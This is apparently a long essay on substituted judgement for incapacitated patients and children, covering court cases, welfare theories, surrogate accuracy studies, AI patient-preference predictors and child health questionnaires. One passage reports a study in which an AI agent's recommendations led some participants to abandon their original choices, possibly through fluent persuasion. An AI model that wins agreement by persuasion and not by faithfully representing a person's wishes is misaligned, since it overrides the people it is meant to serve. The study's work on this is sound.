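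Substituted judgement began in property law. In 1816 an English court used it to make a gift from the estate of a man who had lost his reason. He had no duty to support the recipient, but the court thought he would have wanted to make the gift. In 1969 a Kentucky court used it to let surgeons take a kidney from an incompetent man for his brother. The court presumed he would have agreed, since the brothers' relationship meant both would benefit. The donor may well have benefited, but it is easy to presume that a person would have chosen what suits someone else.

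### New York refuses to ask

In 1981 New York's highest court faced a similar case and refused to ask what the patient would have chosen. John Storar was 52, with a mental age of about 18 months, and had lived in a state institution since he was five. He was dying of bladder cancer and continuously losing blood. His mother, a widow of 77 who visited him almost every day, wanted his blood transfusions stopped, and the institution wanted to continue them.

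Judge Wachtler (1981), in *Eichner v. Dillon*, called it unrealistic to try to determine what Storar would want if he were competent. He quoted an expert witness who had compared this to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

The court also decided the case of Brother Joseph Fox in the same opinion. Fox was an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who was in a vegetative state after an operation went wrong. He had discussed the Quinlan case with his community and said that he would not want a respirator in those circumstances, and he repeated this a couple of months before he went into hospital. The court approved the removal of his respirator because there was clear and convincing evidence that he had made the decision himself. Storar had never been able to make such a decision, so the court treated him legally as an infant. A parent may choose between reasonable treatments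 for an infant, but may not refuse treatment that the child needs to stay alive.

The two men's treatments differed as much as the legal tests. Chemotherapy would have made Saikewicz ill straight away, whereas the transfusions gave Storar the energy to feed himself, walk, run, and steal cigarette butts, which he tried to eat. Wachtler accepted a comparison of the transfusions to food. Judge Jones, who dissented in Storar's case, emphasised findings that staff had recently had to tie Storar's arm down to stop him pulling out the needle, that the transfusions made it more painful for him to urinate, and that he now seldom left his room. A court that considered only Storar's comfort could have decided either way.

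His mother believed he would want the transfusions to stop, because he disliked them and tried to avoid them. But she also told the trial court that nobody had explained what would happen without them, and that she was not sure whether he would die sooner. She knew her son well but not the consequences of her decision, so Hibbard's agent, which works out the consequences itself, might have helped her.

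### Whether the Massachusetts test makes sense

The snow-in-summer objection is right about one version of the question, which asks whether Saikewicz would choose chemotherapy for himself if he were competent. He would then understand what the drip was for, so he would not feel the terror and confusion that counted so heavily against treatment. He would be much like the other patients, most of whom accept chemotherapy.

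The court must have meant that a competent Saikewicz would be choosing for the man he really was, who would not understand the drip. We can make sense of this instruction, but it is harder to say how the competent man would decide. He might care more about the chance of a few more months or about a peaceful death, and nothing in Saikewicz's life shows which.

Philosophers sometimes use a similar figure to explain what is good for people. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes the ideal adviser theory, which holds that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you actually are. One difficulty is that this adviser might despise you. A Saikewicz who suddenly became competent might be so horrified by his former life that he wanted it to end. We could require the adviser to want only what is good for the person, but then we would need to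 know what that is before we could use the adviser.

The Massachusetts court insisted on something like this when it refused to let disability reduce the value of Saikewicz's life. With that restriction, its test is coherent, but in his case it amounts to asking what was best for him. The guardian ad litem had recommended against treatment because he thought that was in Saikewicz's best interests, and the court reached the same result from the same facts. Liacos admitted that a court might have to rely more on objective criteria for someone like Saikewicz, but he denied that it had to stop considering what the man himself wanted.

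The test still improved on other courts' approach. Several had assumed that a person's best interests always required treatment when his life was in immediate danger. Asking how the treatment would seem to Saikewicz led the court to consider his fear and confusion, which a doctor comparing survival rates could have missed.

The court also considered Saikewicz's *future* incompetence, which matters because a real child of two years and eight months would be frightened by a drip too. In *Custody of a Minor* (1978), the same court upheld an order for chemotherapy for a two-year-old with leukaemia whose parents had stopped giving it to him. Unlike Saikewicz, he had a substantial chance of being cured and of growing up to understand why the treatment had hurt.

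### Who should make the decision

In the Quinlan case, the New Jersey court had left the decision to Quinlan's guardian, family and doctors, consulting with a hospital ethics committee. Liacos insisted that decisions like the one about Saikewicz belonged to judges. Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, objected that this went against medical tradition and would needlessly prolong the suffering of many seriously ill people. In the Storar case, Judge Jones similarly argued that courts are too slow for such decisions and have no special competence to make them. Storar and Fox had both died before the court ruled.

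But a court hearing can bring out facts that a single guardian would miss. On appeal, the officials who had brought the Saikewicz case produced studies that cast doubt on whether chemotherapy works less well in patients over 60. The trial judge, who had counted Saikewicz's age against treatment, had not been shown these studies. Liacos recommended that in future cases the guardian ad litem present every reasonable argument for prolonging the patient's life, so that the judge would hear both sides.

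A value-learning system could easily copy this procedure by presenting a modelled parent with the best case for a different rating before accepting the one she gave. This would catch some answers that rest on factual mistakes, though it would not make the parent the right person to ask.

### What is good for someone with few wants

If substituted judgement for Saikewicz comes down to best interests, someone has to say what his interests were, and the legal standard does not include a theory of what makes a life good. In the Storar case, doctors could tell the court that transfusions restored Storar's energy, but they could not settle by medicine alone whether a few more months of walks and cigarette butts were worth the needles.

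One popular theory is that people's lives go well when they get what they want. In its simplest form, which Heathwood calls the desire-fulfilment theory, satisfying a desire is good for you in itself and frustrating it is bad for you. Most supporters add that stronger desires matter more. Designers of value-learning systems have an obvious reason to like this theory, because it makes a person's good depend on her own attitudes rather than on somebody else's list of what is good for her.

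Adults want many foolish things, so philosophers have proposed stricter versions of the view that what is good for you is getting what you want. Some count only what you would want if you were well informed. Others count only what you value, and hold that valuing something includes believing it is good. Newborns have no such beliefs, yet they can clearly be well or badly off.

In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin argues that this makes the belief-based theories false of adults too. He imagines a newborn called Baby, whose life is full of pleasure and almost free of pain. Baby's life is going well, so his welfare cannot depend on beliefs about what is good. Suppose it depends on pleasure. As Baby grows, his life stays just as pleasant, and he becomes able to value things, but for a while he does not value anything. If the belief-based theory applies to everyone who is able to value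 things, Baby's welfare has now dropped from very high to zero at best. Lin finds it implausible that merely gaining this ability could make Baby so much worse off.

In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), Lin tests nearly every existing version of subjectivism against the case of newborns. According to subjectivist theories, something is good for you only if you have the right kind of favourable attitude towards it.

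*In defence of welfare subjectivism* (Davies 2020) replies with a two-part theory. Your welfare depends on your judgements about what is good or bad for you if you are able to make them, and on your desires if you are not. This covers babies, and also Saikewicz, who could not judge that anything was good for him but could make some of his wishes known. Davies defends the theory against Lin's objections, but it still seems to have a problem on the day Baby first becomes able to judge, when his desires stop counting and he may not have made any judgements to replace them.

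Even if the theory were true, the switch would be awkward for a system that learns values. The system would measure the same girl's welfare one way at age two and another way at ten, and it would need a way to compare the results before it could make a plan that covered both ages. In *Is children's wellbeing different from adults' wellbeing?*, Cormier and Rossi (2019) defend the simpler view that a single theory applies to children and adults.

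The plain desire theory may do better here than its refinements. Lin himself classes it as a simple theory, because it requires only the ability to want things. Heathwood discusses an account of pleasure on which enjoying an experience is the same as wanting to be having it. On that account, a baby who enjoys her milk is getting something she wants.

The plain theory can also deal with many foolish desires. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that you have become allergic to cherries. Eating it would satisfy one desire and frustrate many later ones, such as the desire not to feel sick. The same reasoning applies to Storar, who wanted the needle out of his arm. Over the following weeks he would also want to eat, walk and look for cigarette butts, and he could do more of this with the transfusions. A guardian could weigh these desires against each other without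 asking what Storar thought about death, on which he presumably had no opinion.

This method is usable for people who show what they want, but it works less well for Saikewicz, whose carers could not even tell whether he was in pain. Somebody would have had to guess how strong each of his desires was, and the result could have depended on those guesses.

### When a guardian goes too far

Courts do not usually overrule parents just because another choice would be slightly better for the child. The paediatrician Douglas Diekema argued in 2004 that best interests is the wrong standard for deciding when the state should step in. Parents have jobs, beliefs and other children to consider, and nobody expects them to do the best possible thing for one child every time. Diekema would have the state intervene only when parents put a child at significant risk of serious harm. His further conditions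 include that the refused treatment must be necessary and likely to work, and that its balance of benefits and burdens must be clearly better than that of the parents' plan.

Storar was an adult, but the court treated him as a child. His case shows that someone still has to decide what counts as harm under Diekema's threshold, even though it gives parents the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Storar was dying in any case, but the institution said that he would die within weeks without transfusions, which sounds like serious and imminent harm. The trial court found that he had two to six months to live "regardless of whether the blood transfusions are continued or not", a finding that Jones called ambiguous. If an earlier death was a serious harm to Storar, and the transfusions were only mildly unpleasant, the state was right to overrule his mother. If the transfusions mostly added pain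 to his last weeks, she was not harming him by refusing them.

It could still fill a gap in Hibbard's design, which has no standard for rejecting a guardian's answer. A system could usually accept a parent's ratings but reject any high rating for a future in which the child suffers serious harm, using a definition of harm that the parent did not write. It would reject the 0.9 from the father for futures in which his daughter cannot leave him, but accept the ratings of the parents who want to move abroad, even if moving were slightly worse for their daughter than staying. The system would still need another source to replace any rating it rejected.

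*Political Parenthood* (Strauss, 2025) gives a reason to think that outsiders may set such limits. Children cannot yet judge what is good for them, so an adult must judge for them, but Strauss argues that nobody has a natural right to so much power over another person. He compares parenthood to a political office, which the community creates for the child's sake and must limit. He also thinks that adults can judge well for children only if a few caregivers look after a few children. Saikewicz, by contrast, had spent more than fifty years in institutions.

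Strauss begins with Madeline Smith, a foster mother who had looked after a brother and sister for four years when the foster agency took them away because of her arthritis. Both children regarded her as their mother, and the girl had never seen her biological mother. The US Supreme Court rejected Smith's challenge and doubted that foster families had the constitutional protection other families have. A system that looked up the children's legal guardian would not have asked Smith, although she probably knew them best.

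### Will and preferences

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, takes a third approach. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. The committee that monitors the convention explained this article in its first General Comment, in 2014, and rejected best interests as a standard for adults. It said that if significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

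For children, the convention keeps best interests as a primary consideration. A girl as profoundly disabled as Saikewicz would therefore move to the other standard when she became an adult, even if her disability had not changed.

The committee's standard avoids the snow-in-summer problem because it does not involve an imaginary competent person. An interpreter would study Saikewicz as he was, including what he reached for, what he pushed away and who could calm him down. But this is much the same as inferring a toddler's values from her behaviour, and it has the same weakness. Saikewicz would probably have tried to pull out the drip, but that alone would not have shown whether he had a settled wish to be left alone or was only struggling as a toddler does against a vaccination.

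Liacos gave weight to the disruption of Saikewicz's "formerly secure and stable environment". Yet Clearinghouse's *Ricci v. Okin* records that a class action begun in 1972 on behalf of residents of the same institution alleged that conditions there violated their rights. Saikewicz had lived there since 1928 and might have been upset to leave simply because he knew nowhere else. If so, an interpreter would be wrong to take his distress as a preference for the institution.

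In the mid-2020s, the law still depended on where a person lived. Massachusetts kept substituted judgement. *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), a state practice guide, explains that a judge may not authorise extraordinary treatment merely because it is clinically desirable. It cites cases that applied the rule to antipsychotic drugs and sterilisation. The patient must be present at the hearing and has a right to a lawyer.

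New York's legislature moved away from the Storar decision by allowing guardians of people with intellectual disabilities to refuse life-sustaining treatment under strict conditions, based mainly on the patient's best interests. England kept its best-interests statute, and Ireland brought in a law based more closely on the person's will and preferences. The United States signed the UN convention but did not ratify it.

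### Building a conception of the good with someone

The philosophers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers think a helper can do more than interpret. In their view, a person with a severe intellectual disability can have her own conception of the good, a view of what makes her life worth living, even if she could never put it together alone. A helper who knows her well notices what she enjoys and whom she loves, tries out ways of combining these into such a view, and adjusts it to her responses. Francis and Silvers compare the helper to a prosthetic leg, which does part of the work of walking while the wearer is still the one who walks.

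The obvious objection is that the helper will substitute her own values for the person's. If a woman smiles during hymns, a religious carer may conclude that she has a faith, while a musical one may conclude that she loves singing. Francis and Silvers reply that a prosthesis has to fit its wearer, and that a helper who imposes her own ideas is doing the job badly. They also point out that everyone relies on parents, friends and teachers to work out a conception of the good, and we do not usually conclude that the result belongs to those people.

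The reply is convincing where the person can reject a choice that doesn't suit them. If the carer takes the woman to church every week, the woman can show that the sermons bore her and that she only likes the music. She cannot correct a claim that she would want chemotherapy in the same way, because she cannot try it and then go back. For that decision, the helper has to infer her values well beyond anything she has confirmed.

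The method also takes years. Storar's mother could have done much of this work during her visits, so her views about his comfort deserved weight even though she was unsure what the transfusions did. Saikewicz's guardian ad litem had one day, between his appointment and his report, to learn what Saikewicz cared about.

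## Incapacitated patients: how well relatives and algorithms predict their wishes

Nobody could check the court's finding that Saikewicz would have refused chemotherapy, because he had never been able to hold a view on it. Researchers can better test proxy answers with adults who can still make decisions. For example, they describe a medical crisis to a woman, ask which treatment she would want, and separately ask her husband to predict her answer. They then count how often such predictions are right.

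The best-known review of these studies is *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. A surrogate is whoever decides for a patient, usually a close relative. The review combines 16 studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about 151 scenarios. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, cannot breathe without a machine and is unlikely to wake up. The patient and surrogate each say whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

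Surrogates chosen by patients predicted their wishes no more accurately than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Discussing those wishes beforehand did not improve surrogates' predictions either, although these are the two most popular remedies. Doctors were even less accurate than relatives.

*I Wish I Knew*, a later study of older couples, likewise cites findings that discussing end-of-life care made surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know" but not much more accurate. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates drew on past conversations with their partner, which made them confident that they were deciding correctly. A value-learning system that gave more weight to confident guardians could therefore favour those who had talked more with the person they represent, even if they understood that person's wishes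 no better.

Some of the errors may occur because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Even a wife who knows her husband perfectly can predict his answer wrongly if he would answer the same question differently a month later.

### Projection

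Surrogates often seem to base their predictions on their own preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and to predict what their partners would choose. Their predictions were similar to the choices they made for themselves.

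Psychologists call it projection when someone reports her own wishes as another person's. It is hard to measure because couples agree about many things, so a wife who assumes that her husband thinks as she does will often be right. Marks and Arkes (2008) devised a measure for seriously ill patients and their surrogates, meant to show whether surrogates gave their own preference instead of predicting the patient's.

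Suppose a couple would give the same answer to 70 of 100 questions. If the wife predicted her husband's answers by writing down her own, she would score 70%, slightly above the 68% average in the 2006 review, without using any knowledge of him. Only the 30 questions on which they differ can show whether she is predicting his answers or giving her own. An average of 68% is therefore weak evidence that surrogates know how the patient's wishes differ from their own.

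Predicting someone's choice is also different from making it for them. The surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation* believed they should follow their partner's wishes, but could not fully set aside their own. The study suggests some surrogates may understand their partner's wishes well enough but still decide differently because they feel differently about risk.

This is a problem for Hibbard's design even if the designer words the question carefully. The result of the quarry example depended on whether Ana predicted Cleo's later ratings or gave her own. If Ana projects her own preferences onto Cleo, she can sincerely answer a request for a prediction and the system can still end up recording Ana's ratings.

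### Predicting from people like the patient

A computer can sometimes predict a patient's wishes as well as relatives can, without knowing anything about the patient. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) started from surveys of what Americans want. In one survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other data suggested that many people want life-saving treatment if it gives them even a 1% chance of an acceptable life.

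From this the researchers made a simple rule, which predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. Many of the scenarios in the earlier studies gave no percentages, so the researchers counted hopeful descriptions as meeting the 1% threshold and gloomy ones as falling below it.

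They tested the rule on the scenarios that had enough data to compare it with surrogates. The rule predicted patients' choices correctly in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates did so in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. On average, knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over a rule that treats everyone alike.

Two methods with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes, though. Imagine 100 patients, of whom 78 would refuse a treatment and 22 would accept it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about all 78 and wrong about all 22. The patients' relatives might be right about 67 of the 78 and 11 of the 22, which is also 78 in total. Anyone who wanted to protect people with unusual values would prefer the relatives.

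A better rule would account for who the patient is. Shalowitz and his co-authors imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. A doctor would enter these details, and a computer would estimate how likely he was to want antibiotics from the preferences of similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts how Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal in 2014 for what they called a patient preference predictor. They proposed surveying a large number of people about hypothetical treatments and about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences. A statistical model would then find which of these characteristics were associated with which treatment choices.

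*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Jox and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version that uses machine learning. The researchers built models to predict whether each of 1,811 people in Switzerland, who had taken part in a European survey on ageing, would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used what a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

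All three models predicted people's wishes better than their partners did, and the best model was 70.6% accurate. A prediction that is wrong about 30% of the time is a poor basis for letting someone die, but it is hard to reject the models for that reason while relying on partners, who are wrong more often.

### A model of one person

A survey-based predictor can only estimate what people like the patient tend to want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose one that learns from the individual patient. They describe a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state for six months, since her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

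They propose fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on text by or about her, which could include emails, social media posts, medical records and any questionnaires she had answered about treatment. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model to estimate what she would want, how strongly she would want it, and how far she would want her family to be involved. Developers could train it more heavily on the questionnaires than on less relevant material such as her shopping history.

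If a patient had left too little text, her relatives could answer questions about her, and the model would combine their answers with everything else. The system could then be used for more patients, but relatives could again project their own wishes onto them.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote that they had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. Other researchers have tested a simpler method, in which a language model sees some of a person's choices and predicts the others. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tried this in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* with choices between cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on daily life and cost. Their later study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, used choices between donor kidneys. *Who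 Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested predictions of individuals' moral decisions, and compared language models with small models fitted separately to each person.

| Test | Whose choices | What the predictor had to learn from | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer treatments | 50 synthetic patients | 5 choices | 53% |
| | | 10 choices | 64% |
| | | 28 choices | About 70% |
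| Cheng and colleagues, donor kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | 1 choice | 75.5% |
| | | 5 choices | 80.0% |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?*, language models | Survey respondents | 20 choices | Little or no better than with none |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a small neural network for each person | Survey respondents | 20 choices | 82% |

The results from Cheng and colleagues are hard to apply to real patients because they come from synthetic ones, whose choices the researchers generated from statistical patterns in real people's answers. In the kidney study, each synthetic patient chose according to a fixed set of preferences plus some randomness. GPT-4, the language model they used, could work out such preferences from a few examples, but real patients' preferences may not be as stable or tidy.

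*Who Gets the Kidney?* suggests that the method matters as much as the data. The small neural networks predicted a person quite well from twenty decisions, but language models given the same decisions hardly improved. This favours training a model on the person, as Earp and colleagues propose, over describing the person to a general model. The language models tested are well behind today's, so newer ones may do better with examples alone.

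### When people come round to the machine's answer

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested a language model with people who could state their own wishes. They asked 15 adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an AI agent to decide for them about CPR. Participants told the agent which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a final illness with relatives quarrelling at the bedside. For each, they made a decision, saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and recorded whether they agreed. Their feedback went into the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

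Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But the agent's recommendation matched their original choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. In the other nine cases of agreement, the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had originally chosen, and the participant accepted this as in line with what they wanted.

The agent's explanation may have reminded them of a goal they had set and then overlooked, or they may have given way to a fluent argument. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, so a designer who counted all nine cases as successes would be scoring the agent partly on its ability to persuade. This problem would be worse in a system that models children, because children have fewer settled views with which to resist persuasion.

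The closest existing counterpart to Hibbard's simulated people is a language-model copy of an individual that answers survey questions in that person's place. Earp and colleagues cite a study that used interviews to personalise a language model. The model predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values about 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers after two weeks, a copy that matches 68 of the 100 scores 85%.

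That is good enough to make Hibbard's idea of asking a modelled person less fanciful than in 2014. However, his rule for children needs two predictions, because the system must predict what the parent would say and the parent must judge correctly for the child. Suppose a model of a woman gives her real yes-or-no answer 80% of the time, and she is right about her husband's wishes 68% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model is right about his wishes only 61% of the time (0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32). For adults, it would usually make more sense to model the person directly, but there is much less information to build a model of a young child from.

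### Objections to the predictors

Some critics think that predicting a patient's wishes correctly is not enough to respect her. Earp and colleagues attribute a strong version of this view to the philosopher Stephen John. It holds that decisions made for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she would have used herself. For example, a woman might refuse tube feeding because of her ideas about dignity, but she would be unlikely to refuse it because most women her age do.

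A personalised predictor partly meets this objection, because it learns from the patient's own words. Earp and colleagues add that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a husband remembers his wife saying she would never want a feeding tube, doctors will take this seriously even if he doesn't know why she said it.

The comparison works if she actually stated her wish. Her husband is then passing on a decision she made, whereas a model trained on her emails about work and holidays is guessing at one she never made. But husbands guess too, and doctors let them. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat any guess, from a computer or a spouse, as the patient's own statement, but it isn't a reason to prefer the less accurate guess.

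*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalised predictor is unnecessary if a patient's messages contain clear evidence of what she wanted, because someone can read them. If they don't, it argues, the predictor is unhelpful because it has nothing relevant to learn from. This is persuasive about a patient who once wrote "never put me on a ventilator", and about one who wrote only shopping lists. But many people fall in between, with hints scattered over twenty years of messages that no relative would have time to read. Researchers could test whether a model can use such hints to make an accurate prediction.

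A patient may care how others reach a decision about her as well as what they decide. One patient might hate the thought of a computer reading her posts, while another might want her daughter to decide even if her daughter gets it wrong. Mainz raises this objection, and Earp and colleagues reply that people should be able to refuse the predictor in advance or restrict what it learns from. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after hearing that relatives often do not know what patients want.

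It is less clear what to do about people who never said whether they would accept a predictor. Earp and colleagues do not choose among four options, which are to ask the surrogate for permission, use only public information, go ahead without permission, or not use a predictor. Asking the surrogate is the most natural option in a hospital, but it lets surrogates decide whether to use a predictor that might correct their own judgement. Parents could likewise decide whether anyone uses a model of their child.

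Predictors may also work worse for some groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often omit the preferences of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have an order telling doctors not to resuscitate them, which the paper attributes partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences. A model trained on these orders could not tell a patient who wants every treatment from one who suspects that doctors will give up on her too soon. According to the paper, models of individual patients should do much better, though this will help least where a patient has left few records.

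Nobody can check any of these systems' predictions while the patient is incapacitated. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* notes that preferences can change radically during a serious illness, so people's earlier answers to hypothetical questions may not match what they would say now. Patients who recover can give their opinion, but the illness may have changed them. Earp and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing predictions with what people said shortly before they lost capacity and what they say after they recover. This would at least show whether relatives or predictors come closer to the patients' own answers.

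### Earlier wishes and present contentment

Even a perfect predictor would only reveal what the patient would have wanted before she lost competence. Suppose the woman who had not wanted to live with dementia, but now enjoys her garden, caught pneumonia. A perfect model of her earlier self might predict that she would have wanted her doctors to let her die.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who described parenting as a wager) argued that her earlier wishes should prevail. He distinguished people's experiential interests in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain from their critical interests in living in a way that they believe makes their lives good. The woman can still enjoy her garden, but she can no longer form a view about what would make her life as a whole go well. Dworkin thought that her life could still go better or worse by the view she held earlier. For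 him, respecting her autonomy therefore means following her earlier wishes about how her life ends.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied that this sacrifices a contented patient to convictions she no longer has. She argued that people who write instructions about dementia usually know little about what it will be like for them, and that many care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a consistent shape. Above all, she argued, the patient has interests now, and other people have a duty to protect her. Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia can leave so little of a patient's former psychology that the earlier person has no authority over the later one.

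The dispute is about whether a conviction can still determine what is good for someone after she has lost it. The usual reason for letting the earlier self decide, given by Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, is that she has a stake in her own future and hopes others will respect her wishes if she can no longer express them. They add that this assumes she has not changed too much. In dementia, that assumption is often in doubt.

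Dworkin's position is harder to apply to predictions than to written instructions. A woman uses her authority over her future when she writes that she wants no treatment if she develops dementia, but not when a model predicts that she would have written this. Someone can therefore consistently think that a written refusal should override a patient's present contentment and that a predicted refusal should not. This seems the safer view when the patient is enjoying her life and the prediction could easily be wrong.

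### What is missing with children

Researchers can use the preferences an adult expressed while competent both to train a predictor and to check its answers. A young child has never been competent, so they have no such preferences to use. Once she is old enough for questionnaires, they can compare her parents' reports with her own, but this checks the parents' reports against what she feels now, not what she would decide if she were competent.

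Wilkinson and colleagues consider whether a predictor could use the child's future self instead. They start with Hannah, a British girl who had leukaemia at four and developed heart disease as a side effect of chemotherapy. At 12, she refused a heart transplant, although doctors thought she would probably die within months without one. She was allowed to refuse, but later changed her mind and had the operation. At 18, she said she was glad she had. If a model could have predicted this when she was 12, should that prediction have counted against her refusal?

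They argue that it could not have counted in the way an adult's earlier wishes do. A woman planning for dementia already exists and has a stake in what happens to her. When Hannah was 12, her 18-year-old self did not exist, and without the transplant might never have existed. They say it would be incoherent to overrule a girl on the authority of a woman who will exist only if someone overrules the girl. Predicted wishes can still be evidence about what is good for the child, but they cannot be a substituted judgement.

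This also removes the easiest argument for using a predictor. With adults, it only has to be more accurate than relatives, who are often wrong about what the patient would want. Doctors usually decide for a child by judging what is best for her, not by predicting what she will want later. A predictor that was right about her later wishes 80% of the time would not necessarily lead to better decisions than a careful judgement of her interests, because she might grow up to endorse something that was bad for her.

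Testing would also take many years, because researchers would have to predict a six-year-old's adult views, wait until she was 18, and then ask her. By then, the decision itself might have made her glad of it, as in Howard's cases. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that people can instead regret whichever choice was made, because every option had serious drawbacks. How adults handle a disagreement may also affect the child's later view. Being allowed to refuse may have given Hannah room to change her mind, and a forced operation might have left her permanently opposed to it.

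The evidence on life-saving treatment would also be lopsided, because researchers can question children whom treatment saved but not those who died after refusing it. If Hannah had died at 13, for example, nobody could have asked her whether she regretted refusing.

Someone would still have to choose the age at which to predict a child's later views. Eighteen has some appeal because the law already makes young people wait until about that age for decisions such as getting a tattoo, and a reliable prediction might spare them the wait. But views at 18 may not last, and the same person could judge their childhood treatment differently at 40 or near the end of their life.

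Wilkinson and colleagues think a predictor would be most useful for adolescents, who can answer questions about their values and discuss a prediction with their doctors. They advise against using one for children who will never be competent, because no later competent self could confirm the prediction. For a two-year-old, a predictor would have to rely almost entirely on surveys of other people. Like the simple rule from 2007, it would be right about her only if she grew up to want what most people want.

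## Children's health surveys: parents report and adults set the values

Health services already use numbers from adults to decide which treatments children get. Many countries compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* explains that economists calculate QALYs by multiplying each year of life by a value for the person's health in that year, where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Ten years at a value of 0.7 make seven QALYs. The value resembles the ratings that Hibbard's agent collects, except that it covers only health and can fall below zero.

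The health state usually comes from a short questionnaire. The EQ-5D-Y-3L, which the EuroQol Group designed for children, has five questions, covering walking about, looking after oneself, doing usual activities, having pain or discomfort, and feeling worried, sad or unhappy. Each has three possible answers: no problems, some problems or a lot of problems. That makes 243 (3⁵) combinations, which researchers write as five digits, from 11111 for no problems to 33333 for a lot of problems on every question. Children aged 8 to 15 can answer for themselves, and an adult can answer for those aged 4 to 7.

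In children's health surveys, a parent often describes the child's state, and then members of the public who have never met the child decide how bad that state is. Under Hibbard's rule, a parent would decide this for her own child, while in health surveys she normally only describes the state.

### How far parents and children agree

Khanna, Khadka and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Agreed?*, reviewed 30 studies in which children and adults separately described the same child's health. Most of the adults were parents, and some were doctors, nurses, physiotherapists or teachers. The reviewers measured agreement on overall scores with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every adult gives the same score as the child and close to 0 if an adult's score is no closer to that child's than to any other child's. They treated ordinary correlations as weaker evidence because these can be high even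 when parents always score ten points lower than their children. The average intraclass correlation across 24 samples was 0.49, just inside the range the reviewers call poor.

For single questions they used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose 20 of 100 children say they are worried, and 20 of their parents say that their child is. If those 20 parents were picked at random, parent and child would agree in about 68 cases, mostly because both would say "not worried". If they actually agree in 76 cases, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Even with 76% agreement, only 8 of the 20 worried children have a parent who says they are worried.

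Real parents and professionals do about this well on emotions. These are the average kappas for one widely used questionnaire, the Health Utilities Index Mark 3:

| Question about the child | Average kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Vision | 0.78 |
| Use of hands | 0.65 |
| Walking | 0.64 |
| Pain | 0.36 |
| Speech | 0.30 |
| Emotion | 0.27 |
| Memory and thinking | 0.23 |

Adults mostly agree with children about things the adults can see, but not about things they have to guess. Speech is an exception, perhaps because a mother who understands her son easily does not realise how often other people can't.

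The EQ-5D-Y shows the same divide. In a Japanese study of 654 parents and children, kappa was 0.91 for looking after oneself and 0.78 for usual activities, but 0.15 for pain and 0.12 for feeling worried, sad or unhappy. These children came from the general population, so most probably had little pain to report. But the review found no clear evidence that parents do better when a child is obviously ill, and agreement was, if anything, lower in studies of children with cancer.

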